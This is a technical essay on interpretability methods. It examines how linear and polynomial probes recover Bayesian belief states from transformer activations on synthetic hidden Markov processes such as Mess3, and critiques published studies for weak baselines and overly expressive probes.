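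Researchers built a probe with the form of an attention head, the part of a transformer that compares positions, and trained it to reconstruct the grammatical tree of a sentence. They estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its tree on average. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, but far less from an untrained transformer of the same design. When they forced the probe's two weight matrices to be equal, as some earlier probes had in effect done, it recovered only 23 bits.

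An attention head could extract these bits, but when Pimentel and colleagues examined BERT's own heads, they found none whose attention closely resembled the grammatical tree. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) comes closer to measuring what the model uses. It reads each layer through the model's own output matrix, which requires no further training, and compares the result with a linear probe's. If the probe does better, the layer holds information that the model has not yet expressed in its output. Easily decoded information can also be a minor part of a layer. In a speech model tuned to identify speakers, *Beyond Decodability* (2026) decoded speech sounds from the top layers, although those sounds accounted for a negligible share of the variation in the activations.

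Ivanova and colleagues tie the choice of probe to the purpose of the study. An unrestricted probe can show whether a property is predictable at all, while a study of what the network can use needs a probe that imitates the next stage of processing. Belinkov gives similar advice and considers relative claims (such as which of two layers makes a property easier to extract) safer than absolute ones. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (November 2026) still reports no consensus on how complex a probe should be.

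Defining usable information by what the network itself can extract also requires specifying how much of the network counts. Suppose a transformer has learned to track the parity of the Even process. A probe as powerful as all the remaining layers together can extract the state from the input symbols, as those layers do, so the state would count as fully usable before the network had computed anything. A probe family modelled on a single component, such as one attention head, avoids this result only if that component cannot compute the parity by itself.

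## What a linear probe can and cannot show

Most probing studies of belief states use only affine probes. One reason is that least-squares regression always finds the best affine map for its training examples, so a poor fit can't be due to inadequate training, as it could be with a neural probe. Another is that attention heads and feedforward layers begin by multiplying the normalized residual stream by a matrix, so the next component can directly use any information that an affine map can read. Neither reason shows that the family of affine maps is small enough. A linear probe does no better than guessing on the binary fraction of the Even process, but that encoding is a single number, whereas the activations of a real layer consist of at least dozens.

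### How many labellings an affine probe can produce

Thomas Cover answered this question for classification in 1965. Take $p$ points in $N$ dimensions and give each point one of two labels, which allows $2^p$ labellings. Suppose the points are in general position, meaning that any $N$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. Then the number of labellings that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is

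$$C(p, N) = 2 \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \binom{p-1}{i}.$$

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves this by adding one point at a time. If some boundary that separates the old points also passes through the new one, a slight tilt puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise it gives rise to one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so $C(p, N-1)$ of the old labellings count twice, and

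$$C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N-1).$$

An affine probe also has a constant. We absorb it by appending a 1 to every activation vector, so 64 activations give $N = 65$.

| Distinct pasts | Share of labellings an affine probe on 64 activations can produce |
|---|---|
| 65 | 100% |
| 110 | 97% |
| 130 | 50% |
| 150 | 5% |
| 195 | about one in a million |

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) notes that a linear classifier in $N$ dimensions can produce every labelling of up to $N$ points and exactly half the labellings of $2N$ points.

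*Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) calls general position a rather weak condition. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, reply that it usually fails for data concentrated on low-dimensional sets, as real data often are. They prove that the count then can't exceed $C(p, r)$, where $r$ is the number of dimensions the points span, so Cover's number is an upper bound. If the 64 activations always lay in a plane, 3 would replace 65, and the probe could produce at most half the labellings of six points.

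Only distinct points count in the theorem, so drawing the same past again adds nothing. Mess3 has only 120 pasts of up to four symbols. Even if a researcher samples 10,000 of them, with repeats, an affine probe on 64 activations could still produce up to 82% of all their labellings. There are 59,049 ten-symbol pasts, and the probe can produce fewer than $2^{720}$ of their $2^{59{,}049}$ labellings, so a good fit to all of those pasts can't be memorization.

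Belief states are numbers, so their probes do regression, where a similar count applies. With $d$ activations that vary independently, an affine map can fit any targets exactly on $d + 1$ points. On $n$ points with shuffled targets, it explains on average a share

$$\frac{d}{n-1}$$

of the variance. For the 59,049 Mess3 pasts and 64 activations, that is about 0.1%.

Concatenating layers changes these numbers a lot. The transformers of Shai and colleagues have four layers of 64 activations each, 256 in total, and a context of ten symbols. For Random-Random-XOR, they found the beliefs only in the concatenation. That process allows 436 pasts of ten symbols, so an affine map on 256 activations would explain 59% of the variance of shuffled beliefs. Shai and colleagues pooled all positions, which raises the number of distinct pasts to 1,046 and lowers the share to 24%. An in-sample fit to the concatenation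 should therefore be compared with 24%, not with zero. The Even process allows 232 pasts of ten symbols, so an affine probe on 256 activations in general position could fit any labelling, and selectivity against coin flips would be zero.

### A weighted tally of symbols

A linear probe that can't memorize can still compute. Suppose a layer does nothing but keep the recent symbols, with three numbers for each position, of which the one for the observed symbol is 1 and the others are 0. An affine map can then form any weighted tally of the symbols. For Mess3 with $\alpha = 0.85$ and $x = 0.05$, the best such tally explains 99.9% of the variance of the beliefs after two symbols. After three symbols it is

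$$\hat{\eta}_i = 0.17\, z_1 + 0.29\, z_2 + 0.55\, z_3 - 0.005,$$

where $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are 1 if the oldest, middle and newest symbol belong to state $i$, and 0 otherwise. This explains 97% of the variance, and no network has done anything.

The remaining 3% is spread unevenly across pasts. After the past 001, the true belief is (0.54, 0.42, 0.04), so state 0 is the most likely. The tally gives about 0.46 for state 0 and 0.55 for state 1. It ranks the wrong state highest whenever two equal symbols precede a different one, which happens in 16% of three-symbol pasts. A researcher who wants to know whether a network performs Bayesian updating would learn more from the error on those pasts than from the overall score.

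### What a linear copy of the belief contains

The belief $\eta$ gives the probability of a future word $w = w_1 \dots w_n$ as $\eta \, v_w$, where the vector $v_w = T^{(w_1)} \cdots T^{(w_n)} \mathbf{1}$ depends on the generator and the word but not on the past. If an affine map recovers $\eta$ from the activations, multiplying its output by $v_w$ gives another affine map, which recovers the probability of $w$. This holds for words of any length. *Transformers learn factored representations* uses the same formula for a wider class of generators, whose state vectors need not be probabilities.

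Conversely, if the vectors $v_w$ span the whole space of hidden states, the belief is a linear function of some set of word probabilities, so a probe that can read those probabilities linearly can also read the belief linearly. If the vectors don't span the space, part of the belief doesn't affect predictions of the future. For example, when a coin-toss generator's two hidden states only record the last toss, a network doesn't need to keep that part of the belief to predict future tosses.

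For Random-Random-XOR, the formula needs words of four symbols. Imagine two observers who know their place in the triple but have not seen any symbols. One stands after the first bit and the other before the third. For both, all eight words of three symbols are equally likely. The fourth symbol separates them. For the second observer it completes a new triple, so the two symbols before it determine it, while for the first observer it is another fair coin toss. The probability that the process must now emit a 0 as the third bit is

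$$4\,\big[\Pr(0000 \mid \text{past}) - \Pr(0001 \mid \text{past})\big],$$

because from every other hidden state the two words are equally likely. A linear readout of this belief thus implies a linear readout of predictions that reach well beyond the symbol on which the network's loss depends at that position.

### When good predictions are enough

For some processes, the belief $\eta$ can be recovered from the outputs of any network that predicts the next symbol well. Let $M$ be the matrix whose entry $M_{ik}$ is the probability of emitting symbol $k$ next from hidden state $i$. The next-symbol probabilities are then $p = \eta M$. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* emphasizes that $\eta$ cannot always be recovered from $p$.

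For Mess3 we can. In the matrices that Shai and colleagues print, the row of $T^{(A)}$ for the first hidden state adds up to

$$0.765 + 0.00375 + 0.00375 = 0.7725,$$

and each of the other two rows adds up to

$$0.0425 + 0.0675 + 0.00375 = 0.11375.$$

The entries of the belief sum to one, so

$$\Pr(A \mid \text{past}) = 0.7725\,\eta_1 + 0.11375\,(1 - \eta_1) = 0.11375 + 0.65875\,\eta_1,$$

and the same holds for the other two symbols and their states. Solving for the belief gives

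$$\eta_1 = \frac{\Pr(A \mid \text{past}) - 0.11375}{0.65875}.$$

In general the slope is $(\alpha - \beta)(1 - 3x)$, which is zero only if $\alpha$ or $x$ equals 1/3.

The formula also turns a bound on prediction loss into a bound on belief error. By Pinsker's inequality, if a network's average loss exceeds the best possible loss by $\delta$ nats, the mean squared error of each output probability is at most $\delta/2$. Dividing by the squared slope shows that the mean squared error of each belief entry is at most $1.15\,\delta$. With an excess loss of 0.001 nats, this error is below 0.0012, while the variance of each entry is at least 0.16 once the past has three symbols. So an affine map from the output probabilities must explain more than 99% of the variance of the beliefs, regardless of how the network computes those probabilities.

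A probe reads activations, which a softmax separates from the output probabilities. An affine map turns the final activations into one score per symbol, and the softmax exponentiates these scores and divides each result by their total. Each score is therefore a log-probability plus a constant shared by all symbols. If the network predicts well, the logarithms of the probability ratios must be affine functions of the final activations. The belief is an affine function of the probabilities, not of their logarithms, so the final activations need not represent it linearly.

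On Mess3 the difference is small, because the next-symbol probabilities stay between 0.11 and 0.77, where the logarithm is only moderately curved. For three-symbol pasts, the best affine map from the ideal log-probabilities to the beliefs explains 99.3% of the variance. A linear probe on the final layer of any near-perfect Mess3 predictor must therefore explain about as much, at least on such pasts and when applied after the final normalization. Only accuracy above this level is evidence of how the network stores the belief.

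In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 with the same parameters. Over ten million training steps, prediction loss and the error of a linear belief probe fell together. The output formula predicts much of this correlation, but it does not predict the result of one run that was ten times longer, in which the probe's error stopped falling, rose a little and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a finite transformer can't express the exact belief, so training converges on a close approximation.

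The Even process is a still clearer case, because its labels are classes. A good predictor gives 0 a probability near 1/2 in state A and near zero in state B, so the log-ratio of the probabilities of 0 and 1 is near zero in A and strongly negative in B. This log-ratio is an affine function of the final activations, and one threshold on it separates the states. A network whose final layer held only the binary fraction couldn't predict the process well, because the last step before the softmax is linear. If we already know that a network predicts well, we therefore learn nothing more by decoding A and B linearly from its final layer.

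In Random-Random-XOR, by contrast, the belief has five entries that sum to one, so it can vary in four dimensions. The process has only two symbols, so the next-symbol distribution is a single number, and three of the causal states share the same value. No formula, linear or not, can therefore recover the belief from the output. If a linear probe finds the belief somewhere in the network, the network holds more information than its next-symbol prediction.

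*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* makes the same distinction. On Mess3, beliefs and next-symbol probabilities are linearly equivalent, so a linear probe cannot show which of them a network represents. The paper's other three families, designed for the study, lack this equivalence. *Transformers learn factored representations* likewise notes that in its processes each factor's belief corresponds one-to-one with that factor's next-symbol distribution. Its experiments can therefore test how a network arranges predictive information, but not whether the network represents information about symbols beyond the next one.

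What a network must represent also depends on its architecture. Shai and colleagues point out that a recurrent network can predict well at every later step only if its current state holds everything in the past that matters for the whole future, because nothing else carries the past forward. In a transformer, later positions can attend to earlier ones, so the outputs at one position don't require that position to hold all this information. Shai and colleagues hypothesize that each position holds it anyway, spread across the layers.

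### Networks with identical outputs

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, two networks that always produce the same output probabilities have final activations related by an invertible affine map.

Let $h(x)$ and $h_*(x)$ be the final activation vectors of the two networks for the input $x$, both with $d$ entries. Each network computes the score of token $i$ as the product of its activations with an output vector, $\lambda_i$ or $\lambda^*_i$. Suppose first that the scores themselves agree. Choose $d$ tokens whose output vectors are linearly independent and stack these vectors as the rows of two square matrices, $\Lambda$ and $\Lambda_*$. Then for every input

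$$\Lambda_* h_*(x) = \Lambda h(x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad h_*(x) = \Lambda_*^{-1} \Lambda\, h(x).$$

The same matrix works for all inputs. Equal probabilities are a weaker condition than equal scores, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output. Subtracting the score of one reference token from all the others removes the constant. If the output layer has biases, the map can include a shift, which makes it affine.

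The proof requires three conditions. The activations must span all $d$ dimensions over the inputs being compared, the two networks must have the same $d$, and the differences between output vectors must span all $d$ dimensions in both networks. The last condition requires a vocabulary of more than $d$ tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has enough, with about 128,000 tokens and 4,096 activations. The Mess3 transformers have only three tokens and 64 activations, which gives two independent differences, so identical outputs fix only two of the 64 directions. One network could hold an exact linear copy of the belief in the other 62 directions while another with the same outputs held none.

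Where the theorem applies, it limits what a linear probe on the final layer can reveal. If an affine probe reads some property from the first network, inverting the map between the networks gives an affine probe that reads it equally well from the second. If one network tracks a parity symbol by symbol and another produces the same outputs from a huge lookup table, linear probes on their final layers must give the same results. Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version. If the two networks' scores differ by at most $\varepsilon^2$ in mean square, some linear map aligns their activations with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon^2/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of the second network's output matrix.

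### Why polynomials

Lee and Kondor use this result to choose a probe family. If an affine change of coordinates makes no difference to what a network does, they argue, it should make no difference to what a probe family can find. They consider sets of continuous score functions that meet three requirements:

- the set is closed under addition and multiplication by constants;
- it has a finite number of dimensions, which keeps the probe simple;
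- applying any invertible affine map to the activations first gives another function in the set.

The only sets that qualify are the set containing only zero and the sets of all polynomials of degree at most $\ell$, where $\ell$ is a whole number. Affine maps are the case $\ell = 1$.

The proof starts with shifts of the coordinates. A finite-dimensional set that is closed under shifts is also closed under taking derivatives, so its members must be sums of polynomials multiplied by exponentials. Stretching the coordinates then rules out the exponentials, because a set containing $e^{a}$ would also contain $e^{2a}$, $e^{3a}$ and so on, which together span infinitely many dimensions. Finally, mixing the coordinates turns any polynomial of a given degree into all the others of that degree.

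Higher-degree polynomial probes can find relations that affine probes miss. In one of Lee and Kondor's tests, a random affine map embedded two values, each $+1$ or $-1$, in 64 dimensions, and the label recorded whether they were equal (the exclusive-or problem). A linear probe was right 50.1% of the time, which is chance, and a quadratic probe was always right, because the product of the two values gives the answer. If a layer stores $k$ symbols as separate $\pm 1$ values, their parity is the product of all $k$ values, so decoding it requires a polynomial of degree $k$. Lee and Kondor also tested parity tasks arranged on a circle, which required degrees from 2 to 8, and found that polynomials one degree too low stayed at chance.

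But the number of coefficients grows quickly with the degree of the polynomial. On 64 activations, an affine score has 65 coefficients, a quadratic 2,145 and a cubic 47,905. Cover's theorem applies to these families too, with the number of coefficients in place of $N$. If the cubic features are in general position, a cubic probe can produce nearly every labelling of all 59,049 ten-symbol pasts of Mess3. Cubic probes are therefore too expressive for this purpose, even though they pass Lee and Kondor's test for shallowness.

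Their theorem doesn't show that small neural probes depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Two-layer networks of a fixed width are stable under affine changes of coordinates, because their first step is an affine map and can absorb the change. They fail the theorem's first requirement, closure under addition, because the sum of two such networks is generally twice as wide. Lee and Kondor get their best results in several experiments with quadratic probes of restricted rank, which are not closed under addition either. A limit on the nuclear norm, by contrast, does depend on the coordinates.

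The symmetry is exact only at the final readout. Lee and Kondor say that middle layers may obey weaker, richer or only approximate symmetries, which could call for other probe families. The theorem therefore gives no direct reason to prefer linear probes in the inner layers, where information about more than the next symbol is likely to be.

### A transformer built by hand

Predicting Random-Random-XOR perfectly doesn't require a linear copy of the belief. Shai and colleagues report that Rick Goldstein, in a 2024 hackathon project, chose by hand the weights of a transformer that solves the task perfectly but doesn't represent the belief geometry linearly.

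One such network is enough to refute the claim that optimal prediction implies linear decodability. A nonlinear probe might or might not find the beliefs in it, and the injectivity theorem for transformers doesn't settle this, since hand-picked weights can fall among its exceptions. The example also doesn't show how likely training is to find such a solution. Given this example, Shai and colleagues regard linear representation in their trained networks as a substantive empirical finding. That is fair for Random-Random-XOR, provided that the fit is clearly better than 256 activations can achieve on shuffled beliefs. The finding is much less substantive for the final layer on Mess3, where good prediction nearly guarantees linear representation.

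### Interpreting failure and success

If a linear probe fails on a layer despite training on many more distinct pasts than the layer has activations, the failure shows that no affine map of that layer gives the belief to the accuracy in question. A component that reads the layer therefore cannot obtain the belief in its first, linear step. The layer may still contain the information, and a later component could compute the belief from it, as a network with a parity circuit could from the binary fraction.

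Shai and colleagues found that, for Random-Random-XOR, linear probes failed on every single layer but succeeded on the concatenation of all layers. This result is harder to interpret because no component of a transformer receives the concatenation as its input. An attention head in the second layer, for example, reads only the residual stream at that layer. Heads in different layers can together use all of the concatenated activations when they process later symbols, so the result fits the hypothesis that the belief is spread across layers. But linear probes are usually justified by their resemblance to what the next component does, and that justification doesn't apply to a probe on the concatenation.

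If a linear probe succeeds on new pasts, the layer separates different beliefs and arranges them so that one affine map recovers them all, along with the probability of every future word. Judging whether training produced this arrangement requires running the same probe on the input symbols, where it already does very well for short Mess3 pasts. A probe can also succeed on different representations. *Transformers learn factored representations* studies processes made of five independent parts, each with a three-dimensional state vector. A network could store one joint belief, which varies in 242 dimensions, or five separate beliefs, which together vary in ten. A linear probe for the belief about any one part succeeds in both cases, because adding up entries of the joint belief gives the separate one. The researchers therefore had to count the dimensions in which the network's activations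 varied to find out which it used.

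## What probing experiments on known processes show

In the experiment that started this line of work, Shai and colleagues trained their transformer on Mess3 for a million steps, with 64 fresh sequences at every step. They then fitted one affine map from the final residual stream to the true beliefs, using every possible input. The map's output reproduced the fractal. They report a mean squared error of 0.0004, or 0.0003 when they read the activations after the final normalization.

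In fits repeated at several points in training, the error fell and the fractal grew sharper as the network's predictions improved. The number of activations stayed the same, so the improvement must come from training. This comparison is therefore a more useful control than the shuffled pairings or the held-out check, which gave a similar error. The comparison doesn't measure how good the fit would have been for a network that stored only a few recent symbols.

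### How much of a Mess3 belief depends on recent symbols

We can calculate this from the transition matrices. Let $\eta$ be the belief after a long past and $\eta_k$ the belief of an ideal observer who sees only the last $k$ symbols. Since $\eta_k$ is the average of $\eta$ over everything that could have come earlier,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\eta) = \mathrm{Var}(\eta_k) + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \eta - \eta_k \rVert^2,$$

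where the variances are sums over the three entries. The variance of $\eta_k$ is therefore exactly the part of the belief's variance that the last $k$ symbols determine. These are the values for the parameters that Shai and colleagues used.

| Symbols remembered | Share of the belief's variance | Mean squared error per entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.032 |
| 2 | 93% | 0.011 |
| 3 | 98.5% | 0.0025 |
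| 4 | 99.5% | 0.0007 |

Mess3 has infinite Markov order, but its memory is short in practice. A linear probe on the last three input symbols, with no network, would explain about 96% of the variance.

An observer that remembers only the last four symbols would have an average error of about 0.0004 per entry over ten positions, because it remembers the shortest pasts completely. The trained transformer's error is about the same size. The comparison is rough, since the result depends on how the average weights unlikely inputs and on whether it sums or averages the three entries. Still, a network can reach an error this small without tracking a long past. Good next-symbol prediction also nearly guarantees a good linear fit on Mess3, so the experiment is a weaker test than the fractal makes it seem.

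### Beliefs spread across layers

On Random-Random-XOR, where the map worked only on the concatenation of all layers, Shai and colleagues tested whether the fitted points reflected beliefs or merely next-symbol predictions. They measured the distance between the map's output points for every pair of belief states. These distances closely matched the distances between the true beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$), but matched the distances between next-symbol probabilities much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$). On Mess3, the distances closely matched both.

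The two numbers add less information than they seem to, because the points come from a map fitted to the true beliefs. With a perfect fit, the first comparison would give exactly 1, and the second would compare two sets of distances that we can calculate without a network. So 0.95 mainly reflects how good the fit is, and 0.31 a property of the process.

The main evidence is the quality of the fit. An affine map on 256 activations would explain about 24% of the variance of shuffled beliefs, and the published fit is clearly better. The error also fell as the network's loss approached the optimum, which cannot be due to the number of activations. Shai and colleagues did not probe the input symbols directly for either process, so their paper has no recent-token baseline.

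### Markovian Circuit Tracing

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) compared trained transformers with two baselines, an untrained network and the last four symbols. His three processes each have four hidden states and six symbols. They share a transition matrix but differ in how clearly the symbols reveal the state. The first hidden state emits its most likely symbol with probability 0.78 in the easy process, 0.45 in the medium one and 0.24 in the hard one. For each process, he trained five two-layer transformers with 64 activations per position, stopping once the validation loss was within 0.02 nats per symbol of the best possible.

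A linear probe then predicted the belief about the current hidden state from the activations. The table gives the probe's $R^2$ on new sequences, followed by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted beliefs, where lower is better.

| Version | $R^2$, trained | Divergence, trained | Divergence, untrained | Divergence, last four symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.925 | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
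| Medium | 0.849 | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Hard | 0.777 | 0.00294 | 0.00293 | 0.00040 |

The probe reaches an $R^2$ of 0.925 on the trained transformer, but it does almost as well on the untrained one in the easy version and equally well in the other two. It scores higher on the last four symbols than on the trained network in all three versions. X concludes that the beliefs are accessible but that the probe gives no evidence of learning.

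### Recovering the transitions

X's main test checks whether the network's activations follow the transitions of the true process, as well as whether the belief can be read from them. He divided the activations into four clusters and matched each cluster to a hidden state, using part of the data. On new sequences, he then counted how often the network moved from one cluster to another and compared these frequencies with the true transition matrix, again using a divergence as the score.

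| Network or control | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Last four symbols | 1.032 | 0.964 | 0.779 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Random labels | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

The easy version shows the strongest result when compared with shuffled labels, but that result almost disappears when compared with the untrained network. Only the medium version shows a clear effect of training in the second comparison. That effect appeared with all five random seeds (p = 0.0086), although X added the untrained comparison after the main experiment. Results for a second transition matrix showed the same decline from easy to hard when he compared them with shuffled labels.

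The last four symbols gave the best belief predictions, but here they score worse than random labels, so the clustering method must be grouping them poorly. This is a fault in the baseline and does not show that recent symbols lack the transition structure.

The target also has a weakness, because the past does not determine the hidden state. Even an ideal observer would name the state correctly only 55.7% of the time in the easy version, 51.7% in the medium one and 38.0% in the hard one, so the transitions between its best guesses would not match the true matrix either. In the hard version, a probe for the hidden state was right 37.0% of the time, the same accuracy as always naming the most common state.

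### Activation swaps and state forcing

X also ran a swap test, in which he replaced the activation vector at one position with a vector from another sequence, taken from either the same cluster or a different one. In the easy version, the output changed by 0.009 when the replacement came from the same cluster and by 0.236 when it came from a different one. This difference of 0.227 fell to 0.072 in the medium version and 0.002 in the hard one.

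The forcing test replaced the vector at position 12 with the average vector of a chosen cluster, then measured how far the network's output was from the symbol probabilities of the matching hidden state.

| Version | No change | Correct cluster | Wrong cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Medium | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Hard | 0.0393 | 0.0223 | 0.0228 |

Forcing the correct cluster moves the output towards the right probabilities in the easy and medium versions, but in the hard version the choice of cluster makes almost no difference.

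The gap in these tests probably shows that the clusters separate different next-symbol predictions, but not that any later computation uses a cluster as a state. X labels the altered vector "resid_post_1", which under the usual numbering from zero means the output of the second and last layer. If that is right, only the normalization and the output matrix come after it, and a swap gives the donor's own prediction.

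### Untrained networks already sort pasts

Research on recurrent networks in the 1990s had already shown that a network's activations can reflect a grammar's states without training. Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, examined the Reber grammar, a small set of rules for generating letter strings that psychologists had used in learning experiments. Earlier researchers had trained a recurrent network on this grammar, found that the activations formed clusters matching its states, and attributed the clusters to training. Kolen gave a network with two state units random weights and ran every string of up to eight letters through it. The activations still formed clusters that matched the states.

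The last two letters of a string determine the state of the Reber grammar. A random network with contracting updates puts pasts with the same recent symbols close together, so it separates the states without having learned anything. A probe is an output function, and Kolen adds that it is always possible to build one that gives these clusters the correct labels.

In *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková measured how much this effect helps prediction. They clustered the activations of a network with 16 recurrent units and counted which symbols followed each cluster. These counts gave them a predictor that they could build before or after training the network. They tested it on a record of a chaotic laser, converted to four symbols, and on an artificial language in which every 1 has a matching 3 and every 2 a matching 4, nested like brackets.

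| Data | Clusters before training | Clusters after training |
|---|---|---|
| Laser | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Nested language | 0.68 | 0.51 |

The numbers are average losses per symbol. On the laser data, where recent symbols predict the next one well, an untrained network already achieves most of the reduction in loss. Predicting the nested language requires a memory of unlimited length, and training brings the loss close to 0.477, which Tiňo and colleagues calculate is the lowest possible value. They recommend always comparing a trained network with predictors extracted before training.

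Tiňo and Hammer (2003), in *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove that the activations of recurrent networks with small initial weights form fractal clusters, whose dimension is limited by the entropy of the source. A fractal is therefore not evidence of learning by itself. The evidence on Mess3 is that the map reproduces the right fractal, with the right past at each point.

Kolen's *Fool's Gold* gives a separate warning about inferring a machine from clusters. He describes a point moving steadily around a circle and an observer who records at regular intervals which region it is in. With two regions, a collection of such points moving at different speeds produces a language that a context-free grammar can describe, but with three regions the language needs a more powerful, context-sensitive grammar. The motion is the same in both cases, so the apparent complexity comes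 from the observer's choice of regions. X made a similar choice when he set the number of clusters to four, the true number of hidden states. His tests on new sequences guard against a purely accidental match, but they would not have led him to the number four.

### Why the two transformer studies differ

The baselines in *Markovian Circuit Tracing* most likely perform well because the beliefs depend mostly on recent symbols. This is an inference, but the published transition matrix supports it. Its second-largest eigenvalue is about 0.65, so even when no further symbols are observed, the influence of an old hidden state shrinks by roughly a third per step, leaving about a tenth after five steps. An untrained attention layer mixes the vectors of earlier symbols, and a linear probe can pick the recent ones out of the mixture. A linear probe can therefore decode the beliefs from any network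 that mixes recent symbols in this way.

Recency cannot be the whole explanation, because Mess3 also has a short memory. The amount of training differs too. X trained on 1,200 sequences in batches of 256 for at most 30 passes through the data, or at most 150 weight updates, while Shai and colleagues made a million. So few updates may well have left X's activations close to what they were before training.

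The stopping rule was also too lenient in the hard version. The published matrices imply that an observer who knew the hidden state exactly would predict only about 0.019 nats better than one who always gave the symbols' long-run frequencies. An observer who sees only the past would gain less, so a model that ignored its input and always gave those frequencies would meet the 0.02-nat tolerance. The hard models had an average excess loss of 0.0190 nats, which is no better than such a model. Their failure to form clusters with the right transitions is therefore weak evidence of what a well-trained transformer would do.

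The two studies are therefore compatible. X shows that a linear probe can reach an $R^2$ above 0.9 before the network is trained, and Shai and colleagues show that long training reduces the remaining error. Neither study shows how much of the final fit on Mess3 was available before training.

### Classical, quantum and post-quantum beliefs

In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) included an untrained baseline and a competing account of the beliefs. They trained four kinds of network (a transformer and three recurrent designs) on each of four processes. One process is Mess3, and the other three have no finite-state hidden Markov model, but a finite list of numbers is still enough to predict them.

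The belief formula from earlier still works for these processes if we drop the requirement that the entries of $\eta$ and the matrices $T^{(x)}$ be probabilities, and require only that the resulting word probabilities be valid. In the Bloch Walk, the entries of $\eta$ describe the state of a single quantum bit, and the beliefs lie in a disc. The Moon process cannot come from any finite quantum system either, but a vector of three numbers is enough to predict it. The data and the networks are ordinary in every case, and "quantum" describes the smallest model that could generate the symbols.

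For each network, the researchers concatenated the activations of all four layers and fitted an affine map to the beliefs, weighting every past by its probability. They fitted a second map to a rival set of beliefs, from a model that uses only the last three symbols. They then compared the angles between fitted beliefs with the angles between the corresponding true or rival beliefs.

| Process | $R^2$, smallest model | $R^2$, three-symbol rival |
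|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.50–0.88 |
| Bloch Walk | 0.99–1.00 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Moon | 0.99–1.00 | 0.36 |

After three symbols, the rival's belief assigns all probability to the triple that occurred, so for the Bloch Walk it is a list of 64 entries with a single 1. An affine map must identify every triple separately to fit it. The poor fit is good evidence that the networks do not keep a linear table of triples. But a network could store the last three symbols one by one, fail this test, and still allow a good linear approximation of the true belief. The comparison therefore cannot replace predicting the true belief from recent symbols.

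Riechers and colleagues also found that untrained networks fitted all the beliefs badly. On the Bloch Walk, training reduced the root mean squared error by more than 80% within 20 to 40 passes, leaving less than 4% of the original squared error. A relative improvement this large is compatible with a strong baseline, since the error would also fall by 80% if the untrained network explained 75% of the variance and the trained one 99%. Training did improve the fit, however. Most of these networks received four million updates.

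The quantum belief is less hidden than its name suggests. With the published parameters, the two coordinates $b_x$ and $b_z$ of the Bloch Walk's belief give the next-symbol probabilities directly:

$$\Pr(0 \mid \text{past}) = \tfrac14 + 0.069\, b_z, \qquad \Pr(1 \mid \text{past}) = \tfrac14 - 0.069\, b_z,$$

and symbols 2 and 3 depend on $b_x$ in the same way. Subtracting one probability from the other recovers each coordinate. The Moon process has the same property, as one can check from its matrices. On both processes, as on Mess3, the belief is an affine function of the next-symbol probabilities. A network needs nothing quantum to represent it, only good predictions.

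The fourth process, FRDN, has only two symbols, $a$ and $b$, but its belief can vary in three dimensions. Riechers and colleagues point out that the next-symbol probabilities therefore cannot determine the belief. All four kinds of network still represented it linearly, and much better than untrained networks did, which is stronger evidence than the other three results. However, every $a$ resets the belief to the same point, so the belief depends only on the number of $b$s since the last $a$. With the published parameters, about 94% of long pasts have an $a$ among their last four symbols, and those four symbols then determine the belief exactly.

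### Longer training on Mess3

Farrugia-Roberts gives the most detailed picture of how the fit changes during training. Each of the 16 transformers had about 142,000 weights, and prediction loss and probe error were both measured on a held-out batch of 1,024 sequences. Both fell roughly as power laws, so each tenfold increase in training reduced each measure by about the same factor as the previous tenfold increase.

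A simple model can produce this decline as well as the later upturn and levelling off in the run of 100 million steps. Let $g_n$ be the activations after $n$ steps, $g_\infty$ the values they approach, and $b$ the values that would encode the exact beliefs. Suppose that $b = g_\infty + \delta$ for some small $\delta$, and that the squared distance from $g_n$ to $g_\infty$ is $A n^{-E}$ for positive constants $A$ and $E$. The squared distance to the exact beliefs is then

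$$\lVert b - g_n \rVert^2 = A n^{-E} - 2\,(g_n - g_\infty)\cdot\delta + \lVert \delta \rVert^2.$$

Early on, the first term dominates and the error follows a power law. The activations can then pass close to the exact beliefs before moving away, which makes the error dip and rise again. Eventually only the last term remains, and the error is constant. Farrugia-Roberts proposed the model after seeing the upturn but before the error levelled off, though the model does not match the measured curve in detail.

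A steady decline in error could mean that the network uses older and older symbols. An ideal observer with a short memory, for comparison, must remember a fourth symbol to reduce its error from 0.0025 to 0.0007. The experiment did not test this explanation, and Farrugia-Roberts claims only a correlation between better predictions and better beliefs. A curve that starts at the first training step is still a more informative untrained baseline than a single number, because it shows when the fit improves as well as by how much.

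### A belief that is complete only at the output

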